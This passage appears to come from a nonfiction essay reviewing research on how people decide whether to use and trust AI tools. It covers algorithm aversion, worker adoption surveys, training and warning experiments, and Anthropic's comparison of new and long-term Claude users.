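Seeing more results doesn't always change people's minds, although the hot stove effect assumes it would. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do or how many airline passengers would leave each US state. Some participants first saw how an algorithm performed. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or on a person's.

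Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster, which is evidence that the quitters in the earlier example lack.

The finding is narrower than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though researchers often cite it as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general. They found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people. Both findings can be true if people start out willing to rely on algorithms and then lose confidence. Participants in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues behaved much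 like this, relying heavily on the model until feedback exposed its errors.

Aversion also seems to weaken when people have some control over the output. Dietvorst and colleagues report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Users of generative AI can nearly always edit a draft or ask for another, so they may forgive more errors than users of a forecasting program whose forecasts they can't change.

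Anthis and colleagues note that much of the evidence on how people react to errors comes from conventional tools that make simple recommendations. In their own diagram experiment, extra errors lowered people's bids only gradually, but participants had to watch all ten attempts before bidding, so nobody could quit after the first failure. The experiment therefore didn't test the hot stove effect, which concerns people who never see a full record. A ridiculous mistake on an easy task may also be more likely to make people quit, as some of the parents who tried Dewey did.

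When people disregard an AI's advice after it seems to make a mistake, they can easily look discouraged even if something else explains their behaviour. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged images with advice from an AI. The analysis treated the AI as seeming to have made an obvious mistake when a participant was almost certain of the answer, saw the AI disagree and hardly changed their mind. On the next task, participants adjusted their judgement in 10.7% of these cases, compared with 22.0% of the others. After controlling for differences between participants and for how certain they already were, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the original gap probably came from people who seldom take advice from anyone.

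### Danish workers who expected to save time

Some people never try generative AI. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024, in 11 occupations where ChatGPT seemed likely to be useful, including teaching, accounting, journalism and software development. About 41% had used ChatGPT for work.

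Workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks, but only about 23% intended to use it on those tasks in the next two weeks. The figure was 36% among people who had used ChatGPT before and 3.3% among those who never had. Across all tasks, the correlation between expected savings and planned use was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they did not plan to use a tool they thought would halve their working time. The most common answers were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% said they were afraid of losing their job to the tool or becoming dependent on it.

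It is surprising that workers said they needed training, since anyone can type a question into ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that this answer may partly reflect a reluctance to try the tool, because workers who had used it gave the answer less often. A low-stakes trial might be the training some of these workers needed. But 13% of those who had used ChatGPT and expected it to halve their time still said they needed training before using it on the job.

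Their reasons also differed by occupation. Financial advisers and lawyers, who handle sensitive information, more often faced restrictions, while teachers more often wanted training. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, although both expected it to save about the same amount of time.

### Being told and trying

If people who have stopped trying a tool can't learn from their own results, an obvious remedy is to tell them what it can do. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in the survey by showing a randomly chosen group of workers what experts thought about six typical tasks in their occupation, with a short explanation of whether ChatGPT could halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality.

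An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), reports the effects in more detail. The information closed about 15% of the gap between workers' estimates and the experts', and more than half of that change remained two weeks later. But workers who received the information were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in those two weeks.

This is weaker evidence against giving people information than it may seem, because their beliefs moved so little. Suppose a worker thought ChatGPT could halve the time for 20% of tasks and the experts thought 50%. Closing 15% of the gap would raise the worker's estimate to 24.5%. Based on the survey's link between beliefs and planned use, the worker should then plan to use ChatGPT on about one more task in a hundred. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small on actual use.

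It also had no group that tried ChatGPT on a task, so it can't show whether trying works better than being told. In the survey, people who had used ChatGPT expected it to halve their time on 33% of their tasks, compared with 31% for people who hadn't used it. Trying the tool apparently didn't change people's opinion of how much time it could save, though it may have taught them how to word a request or whether their manager minded. But people chose for themselves whether to try it, and those who did may already have been more confident with software.

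Offering instructions did not solve the problem either. The researchers let participants sign up for a sheet on using ChatGPT in their own job. About 55% signed up, but only 18% clicked on it.

All this happened about a year after ChatGPT's release, when the free version ran on GPT-3.5. Workers now have much better tools and more colleagues to learn from, so the percentages are out of date. But thinking a tool would help may still be only weakly related to using it.

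### Workers with access who don't use AI

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 32% used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other 47% used it less often or not at all. Some of them have no AI tools to try. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026) found that a significant share of US employers did not provide access to AI tools or training in how to use them, although many workers considered training important.

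In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees and asked those who had access to AI but didn't use it why they didn't. The main results come from Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* (2026), written for Gallup. The last two rows come from O'Brien and Sanders's *‘I don’t need help’* (2026), an Associated Press report on the same survey.

| Reason given by employees whose organisation provides AI | Non-users | Infrequent users |
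|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |
| Have used AI at work and did not find it helpful | About 25% | – |
| Do not feel prepared to use AI effectively | About 20% | – |

The quarter who had tried AI and found it unhelpful are the closest real match to the quitters in the hot stove example. They are a minority of non-users, so bad trials at work can't be the main reason for non-use. Bad experiences might still account for more of it than that figure suggests, because people could have had one at home or heard about a colleague's.

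The survey can't show how many of these people were wrong to stop. Suppose an AI tool is right 80% of the time in half of all jobs and 20% of the time in the other half, and everyone quits if their first trial fails. One in five quitters would be giving up a tool that is usually right for their job. If the tool were right 80% of the time in nine jobs out of ten, and 20% of the time in the rest, that share would rise to about 69%. As AI tools become reliable in more jobs, fewer people will have a bad first trial, but a larger share of those who quit after one will be wrong to do so.

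*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) followed more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Since 2024, most of the growth in frequent AI use has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, rather than from new people starting. This fits the hot stove effect, since people who keep trying a tool can discover more uses for it and people who avoid it cannot. It would also happen if most of the remaining non-users had jobs that AI doesn't suit.

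Whether people feel free to experiment probably matters too. Kemp reports that in organisations that provide AI, 72% of employees who strongly agreed that their organisation supported experimenting with it were frequent users, compared with 44% of the others. Makridis explains this kind of difference with a model in which workers experiment more when they think early mistakes won't harm their careers. Trying AI even on a low-stakes task, such as drafting an email, is risky for someone who fears that a manager will call it cheating. Kemp's figures are only correlations, however, and enthusiastic users may be more likely to notice that their employer supports them.

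### Two trials that encourage people to try

Giuntella and colleagues plan to test two ways of encouraging workers to experiment. They describe the first study in *Making Workers AI Ready* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record plans for randomised trials. About 3,000 US workers do a task from their line of work, such as writing or coding, and choose whether to use AI.

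Before the task, half of the participants read a short message about evidence that AI can raise productivity, which is meant to encourage hands-on use where little is at stake. Half, chosen independently, read that they are free to use AI or not and that their choice won't affect their pay. A quarter of participants therefore see both messages, and a quarter see neither. The researchers expect about half of people to use AI without any encouragement, and the study is large enough to detect a change of about five percentage points.

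A second entry, *Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)* (2026), describes a smaller version with up to 1,000 German workers, due to run until May 2027. Neither entry reports results.

The design addresses two weaknesses of the Danish experiment. People receive the message just before a task on which they can use AI, so they have less time to forget it, and the second message deals directly with the fear of breaking a rule. But more use would not in itself be a success, because in the study by Yu and colleagues, two tasks with a chatbot made people more likely to use it on easy tasks they could have done faster alone. In the planned experiment, the researchers will also measure the speed and quality of the work, which should show whether the extra use helps. They don't plan to test whether people learn which outputs to trust.

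### Good reasons not to use AI

Some people have good reasons to avoid AI. Whether a tool would have helped depends partly on what the person wants. A successful trial can correct a false belief about what the tool can do, but it doesn't resolve an objection to how companies train AI models or remove a restriction on sharing a client's records. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that some of the barriers in their survey may be legitimate, especially restrictions on sensitive material.

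Preference can also be a good reason not to use AI. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, told O'Brien and Sanders that she uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides, a skill she took time to develop. AI might make the slides faster, but she isn't wrong to prefer making them herself. Some of the Danish journalists and teachers likewise avoided ChatGPT because it made their work less enjoyable.

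Among non-users, 39% don't believe AI can help with their work, and a trial could test whether they're right. Many may be, since current AI tools can do little in some jobs. Others may be relying on one bad answer from an old model, or on no experience at all. People could also give more than one reason for not using AI. Someone who objects on ethical grounds may also underestimate what AI can do, and correcting that belief might not change their decision.

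One way to tell the two kinds of refusal apart is to ask what result would change the person's mind. Someone who would use AI if it worked has a reason to try it again, preferably on several tasks with known answers, but another trial has nothing to teach a person who would refuse even if AI worked perfectly.

Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana, told O'Brien and Sanders that she uses ChatGPT to make letters and emails more diplomatic. She also tried AI for legal research, including tools built for lawyers, and found that it made things up. By experimenting, as the advice recommends, she learned to treat the two tasks differently. Counting her only as a user or a non-user would miss this. Her judgement about research could become outdated as the tools improve, so it is worth retesting now and then.

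## Training, warnings and fault-finding compared with plain practice

Elizabeth Bloch learned on her own that ChatGPT was useful for letters and unreliable for legal research. Employers, schools and developers could try to speed up this learning by telling people about a tool's limits, asking them to look for its faults, or training them to use it. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but they have mostly measured use, trust or the quality of people's work, and rarely whether people got better at judging the tool.

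### Five introductions to a skin cancer aid

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge an AI system more accurately after learning about its limits. They showed 418 UK adults 15 images of skin lesions, each with the system's score from 0 to 100 for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants also saw a reliability score, which was low when an image was unlike those the system had learned from, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

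Everyone received the same general briefing, which included the system's overall accuracy. Ventura and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to one of five introductions.

| Introduction | Examples shown |
|---|---|
| No examples | None |
| Confident | Two predictions the system was confident about |
| Unconfident | Two predictions the system was unsure about |
| Both | One of each |
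| Limits | One of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction |

For each image, participants rated how far they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. They also filled in, before and after the task, a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system. To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues calculated how far people's answers were from six benchmarks, such as the share of the 15 predictions that were right.

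The clearest difference was between people who learned about the limits and people who saw no examples. Their calibration differed on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy, and Ventura and colleagues consider their hypothesis that disclosing limits works best "partly confirmed". The two groups' questionnaire answers did not differ after the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to trust AI. It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident.

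People who had learned about the limits trusted the predictions more, with an average rating of 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. The disclosure therefore did not work as a warning. Perhaps it made the system seem honest, or the demonstration made people feel they understood it. If people start out trusting a system less than a benchmark warrants, anything that raises their trust a little will make them look better calibrated.

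The measure also doesn't show whether people can tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, because it compares each person's average rating with figures for the whole set of images. Someone who gave every prediction the same rating could still score well.

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 images. This is weak evidence against learning by practice, since their statistical model of calibration over time did not produce reliable estimates. Participants also never found out which predictions were right. Jones and colleagues concluded from their chatbot experiments that people need feedback on a system's failures before they will rely on it less.

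Ventura and colleagues conclude that the images people happened to see mattered more than the introduction. Which of the five image sets people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the benchmarks, while the introduction explained about 3%. But the benchmarks differed between sets, so these distances would have varied even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70. It is fairer to compare effects on the ratings alone, where the set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

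The researchers also warn that the scenario was artificial and that participants may not have cared much about detecting skin cancer. The three ratings of each prediction were nearly interchangeable, so participants may not have distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate.

### Warnings that change opinions but not decisions

Written warnings have a poor record. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a random half of a group of final-year school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text may also have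 made students reject more correct recommendations, which is a risk with any general warning.

Warnings that appear during a conversation may have more effect. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people thought a chatbot's answers were less consistently correct after using a tool that displayed such warnings, though their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. Of 45 participants, 27 said they had become more cautious or less trusting even when the tool was off. The researchers did not measure whether the answers people doubted were actually wrong.

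People can also change their opinion of a chatbot without changing how they respond to it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a chatbot that sided with them in a personal dispute, but not how much it swayed them. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes this as one of three ways feedback can fail. In the other two, people's stated beliefs don't change or change too little.

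### Looking for faults and coming away reassured

Asking people to find a chatbot's faults themselves sounds more promising, since it resembles the advice to test a tool where they are least sure of it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to check a chatbot for problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants held 551 conversations with it, mostly about issues related to their everyday use, and flagged any problems they noticed.

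Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were also less likely to flag anything.

The new ratings were higher, but nothing shows that they were more accurate. Tolsdorf and colleagues measured how trustworthy people found the chatbot but did not compare this with how often it was wrong or unfair. They think people relied on surface cues, such as how useful the answers were. *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, the University of Maryland's account of the research, also lists a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations. It gives the example of a user who confirms that a chatbot won't explain how to make a bomb but overlooks its subtler social biases.

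It can be reasonable to trust a chatbot somewhat more after looking for faults and finding none. How much more depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if there was one.

| Chance that the search would reveal the bias if it existed | Chance that the chatbot is biased after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

When a search for bias finds nothing, an expert who would detect the bias nine times out of ten has good reason to feel reassured, but an amateur who would detect it one time in five may feel just as reassured despite having learned very little. Tolsdorf told the university that lay users "seem to initially lack effective strategies" for this kind of testing.

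Trusting a chatbot more after finding a fault is harder to justify, but it could be reasonable for someone who had expected several faults and found only one. Part of the rise in trust may also have come from having a few helpful conversations.

### Training that raised use or output

Three randomised studies tested training or guidance for people using AI in study or work. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, studied 164 law students who took an exam that involved spotting legal issues. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap at a company training day. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 university students teach themselves about language models for three days.

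| Study | Training or guidance | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Bao | About ten minutes of training in using a chatbot | Optional chatbot access without training | 41% used it, against 26%, and grades were 0.27 points higher |
| Farach and colleagues | Training in treating Microsoft's Copilot as a "thought partner", with practice in refining requests | Standard training in Copilot's features | Average mark of 18.1 out of 20, against 17.3, which could be chance |
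| Anand and Idan | A roadmap of topics for beginners studying with ChatGPT | Beginners with ChatGPT and no roadmap | Average exam score of 45%, against 38%, which could be chance |

The three studies measured how much people used AI, what they believed about it in general, and how well they performed. None measured whether people became better calibrated about AI or better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

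Chen and Bao have the clearest result. Students with access to the chatbot but no training did no better than students without access, so the training seems to have made the difference. Chen and Bao think it worked mainly by getting more students to use the chatbot, though the evidence for this is imprecise. Greater use can hardly be the whole explanation if the effect was as large as estimated. Training raised use by 15 percentage points, so if only those extra users benefited, each would have had to gain 1.8 grade points, nearly the difference between a C and an A, to raise the average by 0.27. Either the training also helped in other ways or the true effect is smaller. The reported p-value implies a range of about 0.03 to 0.51 points for the effect, so a much smaller one is quite possible.

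The biggest problem with the Gap experiment is that many people handed in nothing. Farach and colleagues emphasise that 77% of documents from people with thought-partner training got full marks, compared with 62% from people with standard training. They chose this comparison after seeing that 68% of all documents had full marks. But 55% of the thought-partner group submitted no document, compared with 37% of the standard group. If missing documents count as failures, the advantage disappears, because 67 of the 194 people with thought-partner training got full marks, compared with 76 of the 194 with standard training.

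The thought-partner group also worked in the afternoon and the other group in the morning. Earlier in the session, Farach and colleagues had required pairs in the afternoon group to discuss a plan by video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Many could not get the call to work or did not use Copilot together. The afternoon pairs' plans scored 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for pairs who could work as they liked. No plan was produced by 27% of the afternoon pairs, compared with 4% of the others. Some people may have started the second task tired or annoyed. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, but they report these weaknesses.

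Anand and Idan focus mainly on what they call AI interaction competence, the skill of writing good requests, checking the answers and refining them. Students with more of this skill gained more from ChatGPT, but students with better grades did not gain more. Anand and Idan conclude that firms should teach the skill in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, but their experiment included no such training. The more skilled students may also have differed in other ways, such as motivation. It is also unclear how the skill was measured, because the paper lists it among the things students rated in themselves but later states that they did not rate it.

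The experiment includes a rough comparison between guidance and more practice. A third group of beginners studied with ChatGPT for four hours a day and scored 37%, about the same as the 38% for those who studied for three. The roadmap group scored somewhat higher without the extra hour. Its scores also varied less, and the roadmap seemed to help the students least skilled with AI the most. But the roadmap was about the subject, and students had no reason to keep track of when ChatGPT was wrong.

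Training can therefore lead people to use AI more, and perhaps to do better work, without making them better at judging AI. The prompting overview given to consultants at BCG may have had this effect.

### A workshop that practised judging answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring judgement. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a request would get a satisfactory answer, sent it, evaluated the answer, and revised the request if necessary.

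Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of the requests left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete requests, compared with 67% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete requests when judging whether the answers were correct.

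This is encouraging, because the workshop used examples from other subjects and the pupils still applied the habit to science. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the classes may have differed beforehand, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. An answer to an incomplete request may also be vague rather than false, and pupils who learned to notice vague answers might still miss a wrong number in a fluent one. The researchers did not set out to teach fact-checking.

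The workshop succeeded and Puppart and Aru's text did not, which might mean that practice works better than reading. This is only a guess, because the studies differed in many other ways, including the pupils' ages, the tasks and the length of the lesson. The workshop also combined explanation with practice, so its results can't show which part helped.

### What a practice session could contain

No study described here tested a complete session to teach adults when to trust a tool at work. The results suggest what such a session might contain, though some parts have much better support than others.

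| Part of the session | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer after each output | Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback, and it changed how much people relied on good and bad advisors | Tested separately |
| A prediction before each output | Clerc and colleagues' pupils predicted whether requests would work | Tested only as part of a workshop |
| Known failures among the examples | A highly reliable tool may make no errors in a short session | Inferred |
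| Tasks like the user's own | What people learn on one task may not apply to others | Inferred |
| A running record of results | *The Belief Update Gate* suggests it for people whose beliefs don't respond to feedback | Inferred |

Even the best-supported part has a limitation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, correct answers did not teach people to recognise false arguments. A session should therefore also give people time to review each wrong output and work out whether anything in it could have revealed the error. Sometimes nothing could have, which means that outputs of that kind need an outside check.

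The unconfident examples in the skin-lesion study made no difference, but this is weak evidence against including failures. The system was unsure about those predictions, which were not necessarily wrong. Participants also only looked at them, which is different from predicting that a tool will succeed at a task and then seeing it fail.

The case for practising on the person's own kind of work rests mostly on reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned*, a training provider's account of its own courses, describes lawyers becoming less sceptical when they saw AI work on problems they cared about. The account has no comparison group, and a drop in scepticism does not show that the lawyers' judgement improved. The French workshop suggests that some habits carry over from unrelated examples. Familiar tasks probably matter more for learning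 where a particular tool fails than for learning to question it.

For someone who reviews supplier contracts, a colleague could prepare 12 questions about old contracts with settled answers. The colleague would test questions on the tool beforehand, choosing eight that it got right and four that it got wrong. The reviewer would then work through them in random order.

1. Read the question and write down the chance, from 0 to 100, that the tool will get it right.
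2. Read the tool's answer and write down a new estimate.
3. See the correct answer and look for anything that could have revealed an error.
4. After all 12, compare the average estimate for right answers with the average for wrong ones.

The first estimates show whether the reviewer knows which questions suit the tool, and the second show whether they can spot a bad answer. A reviewer whose second estimates average 85 for right answers and 80 for wrong ones can barely tell them apart, while one whose averages are 85 and 40 can tell them apart well. With 12 answers, these averages give only a rough indication.

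Because the failures are chosen deliberately, a third of the answers in this session are wrong, whereas the tool might be wrong only 3% of the time in everyday work. A reviewer who takes the session as a fair sample will trust the tool too little, so the colleague should explain that errors are more common in the session than in normal use and give the usual error rate if anyone knows it.

The difference also changes how often a suspicion is correct. Suppose the reviewer learns to suspect 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In the session, 80% of the suspected answers would be wrong. At work, with an error rate of 3%, only about 20% would be. The reviewer should therefore check suspected answers rather than reject them outright.

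A fair test of such a session would randomly assign people either to the session or to the same amount of time using the tool freely, then ask both groups to judge new outputs without being told which are correct. If the second group had no practice, any benefit could come from time with the tool rather than from the session itself. The new outputs would need to include both right and wrong answers, to show whether people had become better at judging them or just more suspicious of all of them.

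If a tool is wrong 3% of the time, finding four failures would take about 130 questions on average, which is far too many for one person preparing a short session. An employer could collect failures from the corrections staff already make, but would have to rerun those questions after each update to see which ones the tool still gets wrong.

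## Do long-term users get better results?

Few people will attend a practice session built around a tool's known errors. Most learn about AI through months of ordinary use, if they learn at all. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an Economic Index report from the company that makes Claude, gives some idea of how that use affects people. It covers a million conversations from one week in February 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer website, and compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

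The long-term users got better results, but it is much less clear that they had learned how to get them, or that they were better at judging when to trust Claude.

### Newer and long-term users compared

Anthropic used Claude to classify the conversations. The figures below come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary that reproduces the report's comparison.

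| Share of conversations | Newer users | Long-term users |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| For work | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Personal | 44.3% | 40.3% |
| Direct delegation: Claude does the task with little back-and-forth | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Iteration: user and Claude refine the work together | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation: user asks for feedback on their own work | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| On the group's ten most common tasks | 22.2% | 20.7% |

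Long-term users delegated less, although Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users might delegate more. Delegating less could be a sign of caution, since someone who goes back and forth with Claude has more chances to catch a mistake. But people also iterate because they want a friendlier tone or have changed their minds. The rise in validation conversations, in which Claude checks the user's work, doesn't mean that long-term users checked Claude's work more.

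Long-term users' conversations covered a slightly wider range of tasks. That doesn't show that each person had started using Claude for more tasks, since a group with varied jobs will cover many tasks even if each person uses Claude for only one.

### From 10% to 4 percentage points

Anthropic's headline is that long-term users had a 10% higher success rate. The 10% is the approximate relative difference between success rates of 73.1% and 66.7%, which are 6.4 percentage points apart.

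Anthropic ran three regressions on individual conversation records to see how much of the gap came from differences between the groups. In the first, which simply compared the groups, the gap was about 5 points rather than 6.4, possibly because the records were different. The second compared people only with others doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap was about 3 points. The third also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, and the gap was about 4 points.

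The second comparison matters because a group can get better results just by asking for easier things. Suppose Claude succeeds at 80% of editing requests and 50% of debugging requests, no matter who asks. If newer users split their requests evenly between the two and long-term users ask for editing 70% of the time, their overall success rates will be 65% and 71%. Comparing the groups on each task separately would show no gap.

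A 4-point gap is one extra success in every 25 conversations, a relative difference of about 6%. Anthropic's summary states that task choice, country and other factors do not explain the 10% difference, but they seem to explain some of it.

However, these controls may also remove some of what people learned. A user who discovers that Claude is bad at debugging and stops asking it to debug has learned what low-stakes trials are meant to teach. The resulting improvement is included in the first regression but removed by the controls in the second. Controlling for the model also removes any benefit from having learned which model to choose. So 4 points could underestimate what people had learned, as well as overestimate it.

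### Did they learn, or were they different?

Peter McCrory, one of the report's lead authors, thinks people improve once they stop treating Claude like a search engine, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. That is plausible and fits Mollick's account of the doctors who typed narrow questions into GPT-4. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* treats the learning explanation as established. Anthropic is more careful and names two rival explanations.

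One possible explanation is that early adopters were different from the start. Long-term users' requests took more education to understand (12.3 years of schooling, compared with 11.5 for other users). The types of request whose users had the most experience on average included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those whose users had the least included haikus and sports scores. Anthropic also says its Super Bowl adverts brought in many first-time users around the week of the sample. Some of them may have been trying Claude with no real task in mind, although the company reports similar results however it defines a long-term user.

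Users' knowledge of the subject may matter more than their experience with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. Sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time for apparent novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. This was a different product with a stricter measure of success, but the difference is several times as large as the one between newer and long-term users on Claude.ai. If the long-term users knew more about their subjects, that could explain their entire advantage. However, the ratings don't cleanly separate expertise from experience with Claude, because one sign of expertise was giving precise directions, which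 people may learn by using Claude.

The other possible explanation is survivorship bias. People who gave up on Claude within six months are missing from the long-term group. Suppose 1,000 people sign up and all use Claude equally often. Claude succeeds at 80% of requests from half of them and 55% of requests from the other half, so the average success rate is 67.5%. If 80% of the first half and 40% of the second half are still using Claude six months later, the average among them is 71.7%, about 4 points higher, even though nobody has learned anything.

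Comparing people on the same task wouldn't necessarily remove this bias. Two analysts may both use Claude to value companies, one working from tidy spreadsheets and the other from scanned invoices, and the second is more likely to quit. The sample also consists of conversations rather than people, so it gives more weight to frequent users, who are probably the people Claude works best for.

### Claude as the judge of its own success

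Anthropic had Claude read each conversation and judge whether the task had succeeded, but it does not know whether users got what they needed. In an earlier report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), researchers compared such judgements with a person's ratings on a small set of conversations. They consider the measure directionally accurate but not exact.

Claude's misjudgements could create a gap between the groups if they depended on how people write, whereas random ones would tend to shrink any gap. In the Claude Code study, managers had the highest rate of verified success, and Anthropic suggests that this may partly be because they are more likely to say when they have got what they asked for. Long-term users of Claude.ai might have similar habits.

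A wrong answer that the user accepts may also look like a success, particularly if Claude misses the error again. Many conversations in the experiments by Jones and colleagues ended with someone persuaded of something false. A user who got better at catching errors, and complained about them, could even appear to be doing worse on this measure.

I would not conclude that nothing was learned.

Most people probably learn something about wording a request in six months of use, but the records can't show how much of the 4 points comes from that, and it could be very little.

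### Better results without better judgement

Even if learning explained the whole gap, long-term users would not necessarily be better calibrated. A user can learn to write clearer requests, and so get more right answers, without getting better at spotting the wrong ones. The table shows a hypothetical user in their first month and two ways they might have changed by their seventh.

| | Month 1 | Month 7, better at asking | Month 7, better at judging |
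|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| User's average estimate for right answers | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| User's average estimate for wrong answers | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| Overall overestimate | 11 points | 6 points | 5 points |

Only the first row resembles anything in Anthropic's report, and by that measure the user who became a better judge hasn't improved. The last row shows that calibration can be misleading too. The user who got better at asking now overestimates Claude by 6 points instead of 11, but only because the answers improved. Their beliefs haven't changed, and they still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

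Some evidence suggests that directing an AI well and checking it well are separate skills. In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 longer conversations from January 2026. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced something such as a document, an app or code. Users in those conversations were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 points) and give examples (13.4 points), but less likely to check facts (3.7 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points). They may have checked the output elsewhere, for instance by running the code.

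A more hopeful result from the same study is that users who built on Claude's earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. Long-term users also iterate more. But a longer exchange offers more opportunities to question something, and Anthropic had not yet compared new users with experienced ones. The programmers who misjudged how much time AI saved them show that experience doesn't guarantee good judgement.

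### Records that could settle it

Researchers would need to follow the same people from the day they signed up, including those who later quit, to tell whether learning or something else explains why long-term users get better results. They could then compare the first-week results of the people who stayed with those of other newcomers. If the people who stayed were already well ahead, the gap existed before they had learned much, but if they started level and pulled ahead later, learning would be the better explanation. Claude also improves over time, so researchers would have to compare each person's results at each point with those of people who had just started using Claude at that time.

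People who choose to practise may still differ from those who don't. Encouraging a random half of newcomers to use Claude more would address this, provided the encouragement increased their use.

None of this would show what users believe. To find out, the website could ask them how likely an answer is to be right, before and after they read it. It should ask only occasionally, because being asked may make people more careful. Someone other than Claude could check a sample of the answers.

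A later Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to records of how they used Claude. Those who delegated more thought AI could do more of their work. They may have discovered this by delegating, or they may have delegated because they already believed it. The survey questions were about whole jobs, not particular answers, so the results can't show whose beliefs were accurate. The report also treats how long someone has used Claude as a sign of enthusiasm, though the same number can stand for quite different things.

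### Choosing the stronger model

*Learning curves* also gives evidence about what users know, based on the models they chose. Paying users could keep the default model, Sonnet, or switch to others, including Opus, which was more capable but used up their allowance faster. They chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Across Claude.ai, use of Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for each extra $10 an hour that a task would normally pay. Among developers who connect their own software to Claude, it rose by 2.8 points.

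Users therefore don't choose at random, but the pattern is weak. They would use Opus only 4.5 percentage points more often for a task that pays $60 an hour than for one that pays $30. Individual users also may not be switching between models. The averages would look much the same if programmers always used Opus and students never did.

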